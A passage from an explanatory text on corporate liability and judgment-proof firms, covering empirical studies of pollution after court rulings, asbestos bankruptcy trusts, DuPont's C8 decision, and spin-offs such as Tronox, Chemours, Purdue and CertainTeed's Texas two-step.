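Something else in the seven circuits around 1998, such as a regional boom, could have caused the increase in emissions at subsidiaries. Akey and Appel checked this with plants that had no parent company, which the ruling should not have affected, and found that their emissions did not rise. The increase at subsidiaries also remained when Akey and Appel left out any one circuit or compared only neighboring states with different rules. Emissions in the two groups of circuits had followed similar trends before the ruling. Emissions into air and water, which were not the focus of Superfund cleanups, did not change measurably afterward.

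The comparison would also show an increase if a parent had moved polluting work from a plant in one of the four circuits to a plant in one of the seven, even if its total pollution had not risen. Akey and Appel still found an increase when they added up each parent's emissions of a chemical across all its plants.

The parents' behavior is harder to separate from the government's. The EPA may have become less willing to sue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it could no longer expect their parents to pay. Some of the extra pollution could then be a response to weaker enforcement. That would still be an effect of the ruling, but it would be weaker evidence of how owners decide on safety.

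An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest compared with the plant example, in which a company with $15 million takes no care at all. But *Bestfoods* only lowered the chance that a parent company would have to pay; it did not make solvent firms judgment-proof, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act still regulated waste at working factories. The study measures the effect of this one change in the law, and the total effect of being unable to pay could be much larger.

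Akey and Appel studied liability for cleanup costs and did not count injuries. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals, but it is unknown how many people became ill as a result. They also did not measure how much companies saved. They write that their setting "precludes a rigorous welfare analysis", so the study can't establish whether society lost more from the pollution than the companies gained.

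The ruling did not change liability for products, because it interpreted only the Superfund law. The behavior it revealed is more general, since a parent approves its subsidiary's spending on safety whether the subsidiary disposes of waste or sells bottled water. Like other findings about polluters, this one applies best to products whose dangers buyers can't see.

### When lenders bear the cost

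Lenders also influence safety, since they can attach conditions to their loans. For many years they had little reason to worry about cleanups, which Levine (2024) traces to *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), where Ohio wanted money for cleaning up a site. The Supreme Court treated the cleanup obligation as a debt, so a company could shed it in Chapter 11. Taxpayers could then have to pay for the cleanup, leaving more money for the lenders.

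The *Apex Oil* case made it harder to shed such a duty. In July 2008 a district court ordered Apex, the successor to a chemical company, to clean up contamination under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act. Apex argued that its earlier bankruptcy had ended this obligation, which would cost it more than $150 million. In 2009 the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against it. According to the law firm Bracewell's *Apex Oil*, the judges reasoned that the order was not a debt because it required Apex to do the cleanup and gave nobody a right to payment instead. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2010, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Apex Oil Decision* (2010).

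Suppose a company worth $100 million owes $90 million to a lender with security over all its assets, and also has a $40 million cleanup to carry out. If bankruptcy ends the duty to clean up, the lender can recover its $90 million in full. If the duty survives, the reorganized company is worth only $60 million, and the lender loses $30 million. A lender who foresees this will charge more for the loan or insist on safer handling of waste. (The ruling matters less if the company shuts down, because then no business remains to carry out the order.)

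Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor, studied companies that operated only in the Seventh Circuit and would therefore probably file for bankruptcy there. After the ruling, these companies used cleaner disposal methods to cut their on-site releases of toxic chemicals by 12 to 30 percent, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*. Many of their lenders also added stricter toxic-waste conditions to their loans. The change in disposal methods matters because the ruling came during a deep recession, when factories would have released less waste simply by producing less.

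A second study, *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, covered companies nationwide. As its researchers explain in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), it compared factories that had released a lot of the chemicals covered by the ruling with those that had not, and companies close to default with financially safe ones. The ruling should matter most to companies that were both close to default and responsible for covered chemicals. After the ruling, these companies' bond and share prices fell, their borrowing costs rose and their bond ratings dropped. They also did more to prevent pollution, and their emissions fell.

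Laura Starks, who discussed the study at a conference, questioned whether it should have covered the whole country, since the ruling bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit. The researchers had already argued that other courts quickly followed the ruling, and that including every company raised the sample from 55 to over 700. Starks asked for the evidence and pointed out that Ohlrogge had used only the 55. A Hoover Institution summary interprets the nationwide findings as a sign that the ruling had influence nationwide, but this is convincing only if nothing else could have produced them. The researchers date the change to 2008, when the financial crisis lowered the prices of weak companies' bonds and shares everywhere. Comparing weak companies with each other removes much of this problem, but not all of it if the crisis hit heavy polluters harder than other weak companies.

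Congress had moved the law in the opposite direction in 1996, when it reduced the risk that lenders would have to pay for cleaning up property that borrowers had pledged to them. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) found that companies then polluted more and committed 17.54 percent more environmental violations, with stronger effects at those close to bankruptcy. The paper's 2026 version reports that companies cut investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent, while production and employment changed little. Lenders with more liability at stake also offered worse loan terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less.

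Pollution rose after the 1996 law, which protected lenders, and after *Bestfoods* (1998), which protected parent companies. It fell after *Apex Oil* (2008), which exposed lenders to more of the cost. Each study has weaknesses, but unrelated events in those three years are unlikely to have all pushed pollution in the direction the theory predicts.

In a separate study of water pollution, Ohlrogge followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of excessive pollution was 50 percent higher, and serious violations rose by 80 percent. Pollution returned to its earlier level once they filed. This pattern fits the idea that owners with little left to lose are careless, since control shifts toward creditors after a filing. But a lack of cash would produce much the same pattern, because a company near bankruptcy may be unable to afford repairs to a treatment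 plant, and bankruptcy can bring in new money.

### One more corporate layer

Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal examined 7,400 business sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. They found that one additional layer of companies between a site and the parent was associated with 39 percent higher toxic emissions, a much larger number than in any of the studies of rulings. The Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the work, summarized it in March 2024.

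This is weaker evidence that layers cause pollution, because no outside event determined how many layers each company had. A group may buy a chemical firm that has its own subsidiaries and keep the firm's structure unchanged. The acquired factories then sit far down the hierarchy, while the group's offices, which pollute very little, sit near the top. Only 6 percent of the sites, or about 440, did pollution-intensive work.

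The 39 percent gap could come entirely from managers choosing to put their dirtiest factories into distant subsidiaries, without those factories emitting more than before. Akey and Appel, by contrast, measured how the same plants changed.

Lee and Bansal have some evidence that the placement is deliberate. Where the parent's home state had strict environmental rules, heavily polluting sites were more likely to be found further from the parent. Where the home state had weak rules, they were about as likely to belong to the parent as to a distant subsidiary. One would expect this pattern if parents wanted protection from regulators, although parents in strict states may also differ in age, size or line of business. According to the society's summary, the association does not prove that companies use subsidiaries to avoid penalties.

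### A laboratory game

In a laboratory, researchers can set the liability rule and observe how much people spend on safety, a figure companies rarely disclose. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) did this with 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany.

The students first earned their money by adding up numbers. The two slowest in each session of 32 went home, and the others played in pairs, each with a potential injurer and a potential victim. The injurer began with 40 units of money, worth just under seven euros. In each of five rounds there was a 5 percent chance of an accident that would take everything the victim had. The injurer could pay one unit to reduce that chance to 1 percent, and the victim could do nothing. Every student made decisions as an injurer and learned only afterward which role counted. They then played five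 more rounds with new partners.

Angelova and colleagues ran the game with no liability, with strict liability and with negligence. Under the negligence rule, an injurer who had paid for safety in that round owed nothing. The victim had 30 units in half the sessions, which the injurer could always repay in full, and 50 in the other half, which the injurer could never fully repay. The table shows how often students paid for safety.

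| Rule | Injurer could pay in full | Injurer could not pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Liability made students more careful, and the two liability rules worked about equally well. The effect was much smaller than the theory predicts. A selfish player should never pay without liability and always pay with it, but students paid half the time without liability and about two-thirds of the time with it.

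The inability to pay in full made no significant difference under either liability rule. Shavell's model predicts the same result for this game, so the finding is not evidence against it. Paying one unit lowers the chance of an accident by four percentage points, which makes it worthwhile under strict liability for anyone who could lose more than 25 units. The injurers always had at least 35. Those facing the larger harm had more at stake than the others, because an accident would take all their money instead of 30 units.

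Testing the prediction that poor injurers take less care would require giving players less money. For a player with 22 units, spending one on safety reduces expected liability by only 0.88 units under strict liability, so the player should refuse. Under negligence, spending the unit removes the liability altogether, which saves 1.1 units on average, and the player should pay. The experiment did not cover this range, so it tested neither Shavell's central claim nor the advantage he found for negligence.

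Students paid to protect strangers even when they faced no liability, though those who described themselves as more selfish did so less often. When students were liable, the more selfish ones did not pay less often than the rest, so liability seems to have worked mainly by making selfish students behave like the considerate ones. The students rated themselves after the game, so some may have based their ratings on how they had just played. An earlier experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter, which had no real victim, produced different results. Its players took too much care at first and too little later under strict liability, but consistently took about the right amount under negligence.

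A game with students can show that a liability rule changes how people weigh a small cost against a rare accident, but it is a poor guide to how much care companies would take voluntarily. A director answers to shareholders and faces rivals that may spend less on safety, unlike a student who gives up a few cents to protect a stranger. The students also could not pay themselves a dividend or move their money into a second company before the accident.

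## Asbestos and other mass torts that ended in bankruptcy

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fiber that American companies put into pipe insulation, brake linings, roofing, floor tiles and ironing-board covers for most of the twentieth century. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites estimates that between 27 million and 100 million Americans were exposed to asbestos. The resulting lawsuits are the country's longest-running mass tort, meaning injury claims by many people over one product or source of exposure.

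An asbestos manufacturer's inability to pay in 1982 can explain what it did in 1950 only if its managers saw the bankruptcy coming. Although nearly all the major manufacturers went bankrupt, that alone does not show that they took too little care because they were judgment-proof.

### What the makers knew, and when victims could sue

Doctors had recognized by 1900 that asbestos caused asbestosis in workers, a scarring of the lungs that can kill. By 1960 researchers had also established its link to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or other organs that usually kills within two years of diagnosis. American consumption of asbestos did not peak until 1973, and mesothelioma cases peaked about thirty years later, at around 2,500 a year.

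Asbestos manufacturers faced serious legal danger only long after asbestos was known to cause disease. Workers sued Johns-Manville, the largest producer, as early as the 1930s, but those cases were settled, according to RAND's 2010 survey of asbestos trusts. Workers who could not sue their employer could still sue the manufacturer. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against asbestos manufacturers for the first time. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, and defendants and insurers had paid $70 billion (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, 2005).

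In the first successful lawsuits, the victims' lawyers produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them, or that the dangers were reasonably foreseeable. So ignorance is a poor excuse for the industry as a whole, although manufacturers who knew a product was dangerous may not have expected to pay for the harm.

### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 under Chapter 11, which lets a company reorganize its debts and keep operating. The filing halted the lawsuits against it. By the time the company emerged six years later, it had given a majority of its shares and the proceeds of its insurance policies to a new trust for asbestos victims, which was worth an estimated $2.5 billion. In return, the court barred victims, including people who had not yet fallen ill, from suing the company, so they could claim only from the trust.

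During the negotiations, the planners expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims, and at one point they estimated the average claim at about $25,000. Those figures imply a total of $2.1 billion to $2.5 billion, so the trust seemed just large enough. It promised to pay every claim at its full settlement value, in the order people filed.

By 1992 more than 190,000 people had filed claims with the trust, partly because law firms had organized mass screenings of workers. The trust was insolvent within a few years of opening, and people far back in the queue sued it because they feared nothing would be left for them. A 1995 settlement revised the rules and gave priority to the most seriously ill.

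### How a section 524(g) trust works

In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the Manville arrangement into section 524(g) of the bankruptcy code, which applies only to asbestos. To use it, a company first files for Chapter 11, and the automatic stay halts all lawsuits against it. The creditors form committees, including one for asbestos victims, and negotiate a plan with the company. The plan sets up a trust and gives it money, shares, insurance rights or promises of future payments. At least 75 percent of the present asbestos claimants who vote must approve. A bankruptcy judge then confirms the plan, a district judge affirms it, and the court issues a channeling injunction, an order that sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust and lets the company return to business without them.

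The statute is also meant to give victims a stake in the company's future. The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own securities and with an obligation to make future payments, and in certain circumstances the trust must be entitled to a majority of the voting shares. This can be a formality. Kaiser Gypsum and a related company, which faced more than 38,000 asbestos lawsuits, contributed a promissory note for just $1 million, secured by a pledge of their shares. According to the law firm Ward and Smith's *The Fourth Circuit's 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*, an appeals court held that this was enough. The parent company added $49 million, but the main source of money was an insurance policy that pays up to $500,000 per claim with no limit on the total. By contrast, Great American's policy for Real Water was capped at $2 million in total, regardless of the number of claimants.

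Victims apply to the trust with medical records and evidence of exposure, such as a work history. Most choose expedited review, in which the trust assigns a fixed value to each disease. Two to three percent ask for individual review, which may produce a higher or lower value. The trust then multiplies the claim's value by its payment percentage, so a victim with a $100,000 claim gets $44,000 if the percentage is 44.

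The channeling injunction takes away the right to sue from people who don't yet know they will need it. Someone who breathed asbestos in 1975 and fell ill in 2005 could not have voted on a plan in 1995, and probably had no lawyer. Present claimants would have gained from a plan that paid them in full and left nothing for people who fell ill later. The law therefore requires a future claimants' representative, who bargains over the plan for these people. Once the trust is operating, its trustees generally need the consent of both this representative and a committee for the present claimants to change the payment percentage. The present claimants are well represented. RAND studied 26 large trusts and found that the most frequently involved law firm had a role at 15 of them.

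### Why trusts cut their payments

Trusts set a payment percentage because they must divide a limited sum among an unknown number of people. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and expects 10,000 claims worth $100,000 each, so it starts by paying claims in full. After it has paid 5,000 of them, new forecasts show that another 15,000 people will claim, rather than the 5,000 expected. The remaining $500 million must now cover $1.5 billion of claims, so the trust has to cut its percentage from 100 to 33. If the trustees had known the true number at the start, they could have paid everyone half. The example ignores investment returns, which are also uncertain. Trustees who want to treat early and late claimants alike therefore have reason to start low, since they can raise the percentage later but are unlikely to get money back from people they have overpaid.

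RAND found that asbestos trusts paid between 1.1 and 100 percent of a claim's value, with a median of 25 percent. The median trust's average value for a mesothelioma claim was $180,000 before this reduction and $41,000 after it. Victims' lawyers typically took about a quarter of the payment.

A trust's payment percentage is the share it pays of the value it has set for a claim, not the share of a victim's losses. That value is meant to reflect what the company used to pay in settlements, so even a trust that pays 100 percent may pay less than the harm. Many victims worked with products from several companies, so someone who receives 25 percent from one trust can often claim from others and also sue companies that are still solvent. RAND could not add up what any one person received because trusts don't publish payments to individuals.

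Trusts spend little on anything except compensation. In 2008, about 95 percent of the large trusts' spending went to claimants, before the claimants paid their own lawyers. The comparable figure for asbestos lawsuits up to 2002 was 69 percent. The figure for trusts excludes the cost of the bankruptcy negotiations, which can last for years.

By the end of 2010, trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, according to GAO, which called this a conservative estimate. The number of victims is smaller because one person can file several claims. In *Asbestos Trust Funds*, the law firm Simmons Hanly Conroy tells potential clients that trusts still had $30 billion available in June 2026, enough for all future victims. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that anyone will be paid in full, because trusts keep money in reserve by paying most people less than their claims are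 worth.

### From insulation makers to bath products

GAO counted about 100 companies that had gone bankrupt by 2011 at least partly because of asbestos. Defense lawyers later put the number at over 140 in an article in the legal publication Mealey's, including at least ten companies that filed between 2020 and 2022.

One bankruptcy can lead to others. Suppose five companies each contributed equally to a worker's disease, and a jury awards him $1 million. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, which many states have since limited, he can collect the whole sum from any of them. Each company ultimately pays $200,000 if all five are solvent, but if two go bankrupt and contribute nothing, the other three pay $333,000 each. The defense lawyer Behrens (2016) described this to a Senate committee as a domino effect, which he said began with mass claims by people who weren't sick.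 Defense lawyers have a reason to emphasize these claims, but data from ten trusts that reported separate figures to RAND show that such claims were common. In 2007 and 2008, diseases other than cancer accounted for 86 percent of the claims these trusts paid and 37 percent of the money, though some of these diseases, such as severe asbestosis, are serious.

As the original manufacturers disappeared, lawyers turned to companies less directly involved with raw asbestos, such as makers of products with asbestos sealed inside. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2024), which campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation, examined lawsuits in Philadelphia. Makers of insulation and heat-resistant materials accounted for 35 percent of the products that plaintiffs said they had been exposed to in cases filed from 1991 to 2000. Their share fell to 12.5 percent in 2006–2010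 and 6.2 percent in 2017–2021, probably because plaintiffs gain little by naming a company they can no longer sue. Workers' actual exposure can't have changed that much, since most of it had happened decades earlier.

Many lawsuits over talc allege that it contained asbestos. Vi-Jon, which makes dry bath products for other companies' brands, filed for Chapter 11 with a plan to send talc claims to a trust. Law360's *Bath Product Maker Vi-Jon Hits Ch. 11 With $25M Talc Deal* reports that the trust would get $25 million and some insurance rights.

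This spread complicates the theory of deterrence. In the plant example, a firm's expected payment depends on its own assets and its own care. Under joint and several liability, it also depends on whether other companies can pay. A careful company may owe more because its careless rivals have gone bankrupt, and making its own product safer would not have prevented the increase.

### The Dalkon Shield and breast implants

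In some other mass tort bankruptcies, victims recovered more than a small fraction of their claims. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, in the United States from 1971 to 1974. The device caused pelvic infections, which left some women infertile. Robins filed for Chapter 11 in August 1985, and a federal court estimated the women's claims at $2.475 billion. American Home Products bought Robins and supplied most of the money for a trust of about that size. The trust paid accepted claims in full by its own valuation and distributed a surplus at the end, although many women took a few hundred dollars rather than try to prove their injuries. Robins's shareholders received stock in American Home Products.

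Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. Its plan did not take effect until 2004. The plan provided a fund of $2.35 billion from the company, its insurers and its two owners, Dow Chemical and Corning. Women received fixed sums for ruptures and various diseases, so whether they were paid in full depends on whether those sums were fair. The company's commercial creditors got back everything they were owed, with interest. The case is weak evidence that the company was careless about disease, because in 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that implants caused illnesses such as lupus.

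Neither filing shows that the company was unable to pay. Companies that could pay also file for Chapter 11 because they want to deal with all the claims in one place and cap the total. CertainTeed, for example, spent $1.5 billion on asbestos claims from 2002 to 2019, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) describes the company that later took those claims into bankruptcy as solvent. The count of 140 asbestos bankruptcies is therefore an upper limit on how many of these companies were judgment-proof when they filed, and it is little evidence of what any of them expected when it sold the product.

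### Did the asbestos makers expect not to pay?

Managers of asbestos companies in the 1940s and 1950s probably did not foresee claims larger than their companies could pay. The few early lawsuits had ended in settlements, no appeals court had yet upheld a judgment against a manufacturer, and the victims of asbestos sold in those years would not fall ill for decades. The expectation of being judgment-proof is therefore unlikely to explain the companies' carelessness. A company that sees almost no chance of having to pay will take little care, regardless of its assets.

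The companies' concealment of the danger is also some evidence that they hoped to keep their assets. A company that expects to lose everything anyway gains less by hiding a danger, because one more successful lawsuit costs it nothing. This evidence is only suggestive, since concealment also kept customers buying and workers willing to handle the product.

Asbestos consumption peaked in the year of the *Borel* decision and fell over the next three decades. This is consistent with companies paying little attention to liability while it seemed remote and more once it became real. But the government also limited workers' exposure to asbestos after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, so one can't tell from the decline how much of it was due to lawsuits.

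The theory applies better to companies that kept selling dangerous products in the 1970s and later. By then they had seen what asbestos claims could cost, and after 1982 they also knew that Chapter 11 was a way out. In earlier decades, when much of the harmful exposure took place, companies more likely sold these products because liability seemed improbable and far away.

### DuPont and C8

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, quantify that explanation for a company that could easily pay. From 1951 DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia using PFOA, a chemical known inside the company as C8. C8 doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 1984 DuPont's scientists knew it was toxic to animals. After a study by its supplier 3M found eye and nostril defects in rat fetuses, DuPont had monitored the babies of seven exposed workers,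 and two of the babies had similar defects. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found C8 in it.

That May, DuPont's senior managers met to choose between giving up C8, incinerating the waste, and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to give up C8. The company carried on as before and then more than doubled its C8 production. A panel of scientists later linked the chemical to six conditions, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer.

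Thousands of company documents came out in litigation, and one puts the cost of the incinerator at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compared this cost with the later harm and legal payments, converting each to its value in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits from making Teflon with C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors | $369 million |
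| Fines and settlements DuPont later paid | About $100 million |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |

For society, the best choice was to keep making Teflon and burn the waste. The estimate of harm covers only the six conditions in the six nearest water districts, values a life at $3.6 million in 1984 dollars, and leaves out all environmental damage. It may overstate the harm from kidney cancer, because it assumes that the risk doubled for all 70,000 people, although some lived much further from the plant than others. But even a tenth of the estimated harm would be about twice the cost of the incinerator.

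For shareholders, the choice depended on the chance of being caught. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, including about $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 lawsuits. The total counts a medical study and monitoring program at its reported value of $350 million. At the 9.8 percent annual interest rate Shapira and Zingales used, setting aside about $100 million in 1984 would have covered all of this. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a possible $100 million bill is worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is above about 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's managers put the chance that high.

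Delay only partly explains why DuPont's incentive was so weak. Shapira and Zingales discounted the harm as well as the payments, since much of the harm also lay in the future. But the payments came long after much of the harm and were too small to make up for the wait, so in 1984 terms they were worth only about 27 percent of the harm. If DuPont had been liable for the full $369 million, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of detection above about 5 percent.

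The 19 percent figure depends on several assumptions. The $18.8 million is what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. If it ran only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8, the cost would be about $15 million and the break-even chance about 16 percent. The 9.8 percent rate is for three-month government loans. An appendix to the article gives a ten-year rate of 13.5 percent, which seems a better match for payments decades away and raises the break-even chance to about 27 percent. The calculation also assumes that burning the waste would have saved DuPont the entire $100 million. But DuPont had already been releasing C8 for 33 years and might have faced lawsuits over that anyway, in which case the incinerator would have saved less and the break-even chance would be higher still.

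Shapira and Zingales's case that the chance of being caught was below 19 percent rests on four events that nobody was likely to have predicted in 1984:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies.
- DuPont's own lawyer left damaging emails on company servers.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let exposed people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
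- The neighbors' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with about 65,000 participants.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. DuPont's overall chance of being caught was higher, because a journalist, a regulator or a different lawsuit might have exposed it instead. That chance may still have been below 19 percent, since regulators knew little about chemicals already in use and relied heavily on companies to report the risks.

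The documents don't show that anyone at DuPont made this calculation. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The memo left out important details, and Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. Some managers may have believed the chemical was safe enough, or preferred not to find out. The calculation shows that carrying on could have been profitable for shareholders even if the managers had foreseen every later payment.

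The same reasoning applies to a drug or an insulation material whose dangers customers can't see. More capital or insurance would not have changed DuPont's calculation in 1984, because the company could already pay the $100 million. The incinerator would have been a better investment if outsiders had been more likely to discover the pollution, or if DuPont had had to pay sooner or more.

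## Spin-offs and the Texas two-step

DuPont was rich enough to pay for the harm C8 caused, but in 2015 it put the business that made Teflon into a separate company. The pollution had already happened by then, so the restructuring could only affect who would pay for it. A company in that position can move its valuable businesses out of the company that people will sue, as the oil and chemicals group Kerr-McGee did, or move the lawsuits to a separate company, as the building-products maker CertainTeed did in 2019.

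### What creditors have to prove

Creditors can undo a fraudulent transfer by proving that the company intended to defeat or delay their claims. Managers rarely put such an intention in writing, so judges usually infer it from circumstances such as a secret sale to a relative at a low price. Without proof of intent, creditors must show that the company received less than fair value and was left insolvent or with too little capital for its business. A company receives nothing in return for a dividend or a spin-off, in which it gives a subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders. Disputes over these transfers therefore tend to be about whether the company was still solvent afterward.

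In a mass tort, a company's solvency depends on lawsuits not yet filed, and American courts usually value an uncertain debt by multiplying its amount by the probability that it will come due. Suppose a company has $500 million and a 10 percent chance of facing $1 billion in injury claims. A court would value those claims at $100 million. If the company pays its owners $300 million, it still has $200 million, so it is solvent and the owners can normally keep the money. If the claims do arrive, the victims will collect 20 cents on the dollar instead of 50. The dividend therefore reduces the owners' expected loss from the claims from $50 million to $20 million.

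Creditors also have to challenge a transfer in time, which in most states means within about four years. Federal bankruptcy law reaches back only two years, but it also lets a bankrupt company's estate (everything the company owns or can claim) use the longer state period. Owners who took money out of an asbestos company while it was exposing workers would therefore have been safe long before most of those workers fell ill.

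Once a company is bankrupt, the right to undo its transfers generally belongs to the estate. Individual victims can't pursue the owners for the money themselves, and the estate may settle for less than some of them would accept.

### Kerr-McGee and Tronox

Kerr-McGee had treated wood with creosote, mined uranium and made an ingredient of rocket fuel, leaving contaminated sites across the United States. In 2002 it moved its oil and gas business, which accounted for most of its value, into a new company. The remaining business, which made white pigment and carried the old liabilities, became Tronox. Kerr-McGee sold some of Tronox's shares to the public in November 2005 and gave the rest to its own shareholders in March 2006. Three months later the oil company Anadarko agreed to buy Kerr-McGee. Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

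The Tronox estate and the federal government sued Kerr-McGee and Anadarko. In December 2013 Allan Gropper, a bankruptcy judge in New York, ruled that Kerr-McGee had acted to hinder and delay its creditors and had left Tronox insolvent without giving fair value. He put the damages between about $5.2 billion and $14.2 billion. Anadarko settled the next year for $5.15 billion, most of it for cleaning up land and water. About 12 percent went to people with injury claims.

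The Tronox case is the best-known success of fraudulent-transfer law against a spin-off, but it could easily have failed. The oil and gas business was transferred out in 2002, more than six years before the bankruptcy. Gropper got around the four-year limit by treating the 2002 transfers and the 2006 spin-off as parts of one scheme. If Tronox had stayed out of bankruptcy until the middle of 2010, even the last step would have been more than four years old.

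Anadarko also argued that Tronox must have been solvent in 2005 because investors had bought its shares and bonds. Gropper gave this little weight because the investors had lacked reliable figures for the old liabilities. He could assess Tronox's solvency himself because the contaminated sites already existed and engineers could estimate the cleanup costs. A judge would have much less evidence if the liabilities came from a drug or chemical whose dangers nobody had yet established.

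The money also came from the wrong people. Anadarko had bought Kerr-McGee for about $16.4 billion in cash, so the shareholders who owned the company at the time of the spin-off had already sold their shares and lost nothing when Anadarko paid the settlement eight years later. A ruling like this can still discourage such spin-offs if buyers learn to check a company's past for them and offer less when they find one.

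### DuPont and Chemours

DuPont was facing some 3,500 lawsuits over C8 when it spun off Chemours in July 2015. Chemours got the Teflon business and other chemical plants. It paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion, largely with borrowed money, and promised to reimburse DuPont without limit for the old liabilities of those businesses.

Chemours sued its former parent, DuPont, in 2019. It alleged that DuPont had made the new company look solvent by greatly understating the maximum cost of each liability. According to the complaint, DuPont put the maximum for the C8 lawsuits at $128 million. Less than two years after the spin-off, the companies settled those suits for about $670 million, and Chemours paid half.

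No court decided whether DuPont had left Chemours insolvent. The separation agreement required arbitration, and a Delaware judge enforced it in 2020, although Chemours objected that DuPont had written the agreement while it still controlled both sides. In January 2021, Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another company formed from the old DuPont, agreed to share up to $4 billion in costs from C8 and related chemicals over as long as twenty years. Chemours would pay half, and DuPont and Corteva would pay the other half. In 2023 the three companies agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion.

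The victims never depended on Chemours as much as Tronox's creditors depended on Tronox. A company can't shed its debts by having someone else promise to pay them, so people harmed by the old DuPont could still sue it. Chemours's promise determined which company's shareholders would bear the cost, for as long as Chemours could keep it. The spin-off mostly shows how heavily the law relies on one estimate. Anyone trying to recover the $3.9 billion would have had to prove what DuPont, in 2015, should have expected C8 to cost, when the first of the 3,500 cases had only just reached a jury.

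### The owners of Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading people about how addictive the drug was. Over roughly the next decade, the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, took about $11 billion out of the company, nearly half of which went to taxes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, with thousands of lawsuits pending.

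Most of the money had left Purdue more than four years earlier. Some creditors may have had longer to act, but the family could have replied that Purdue was very profitable when it paid the dividends and that nobody could have foreseen the scale of the lawsuits. Much of the money was also in trusts abroad, where American creditors have trouble collecting. The estate settled instead of taking these questions to trial.

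Under Purdue's bankruptcy plan, the Sacklers would pay up to $6 billion over many years, and nobody could sue them over opioids again, even people who had not agreed to the plan. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, holding that the bankruptcy code doesn't allow a court to release people who are not bankrupt themselves from such claims without the claimants' consent. The ruling did not affect section 524(g), because Congress had expressly allowed such protection in asbestos cases.

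Victims have so far not ended up with less, although the dissenting justices feared they would. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan under which the Sackler family pays up to $6.5 billion over fifteen years, and only creditors who agree give up their right to sue. In nominal terms, this is roughly what the family kept after taxes. But the Sacklers have been able to use much of the money since before 2015 and will pay it back slowly, so they are probably much better off than if they had left it in the company.

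### How CertainTeed did the two-step

CertainTeed, a subsidiary of the French group Saint-Gobain, sold asbestos-cement pipe, roofing and other building products from the 1930s to the 1990s. It was a minor defendant until the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt in the early 2000s. Its payments to claimants then rose from less than $10 million a year to an average of $80 million, plus $20 million to $30 million a year for lawyers, as Judge Paul Niemeyer (2026) recounted in *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*. Between 2002 and 2019 it spent about $2 billion on more than 300,000 lawsuits, or less than $7,000 per suit. About 60,000 were still pending.

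CertainTeed's lawyers began planning its escape from product liability in February 2018, under the code name Project Horizon. They used a Texas law on divisional mergers, which despite the name allows one company to split into two. Normally a debtor cannot transfer a debt unless the creditor agrees. In a Texas divisional merger, the old company ceases to exist, and a plan written by its owners assigns each asset and debt to one of the new companies. CertainTeed became a Texas company at 9 a.m. on October 23, 2019, and split about half an hour later. By early afternoon, one of the new companies had moved its registration to Delaware and the other to North Carolina.

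The North Carolina company, DBMP, took all the asbestos claims, along with $25 million in cash and a siding and trim business worth an estimated $150 million. The other company, which kept the name CertainTeed, took everything else, including about 97 percent of the operating business. DBMP's $175 million in assets would have covered less than two years of the asbestos bills at the rate CertainTeed had been paying them.

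On those facts alone, DBMP would have been as judgment-proof as Tronox. But the new CertainTeed also signed a funding agreement, promising to pay DBMP's asbestos liabilities and the costs of its bankruptcy. The agreement has no upper limit, applies in and out of bankruptcy, and doesn't require DBMP to pay anything back.

In a two-step, the company that deals with suppliers and lenders stays out of bankruptcy. DBMP filed under Chapter 11 in January 2020, but its sister company did not, so the sister company could keep buying supplies, borrowing money and paying its owners without a judge's approval. The bankruptcy court found that a filing by the whole business would have had "serious negative consequences", and that CertainTeed had never considered one.

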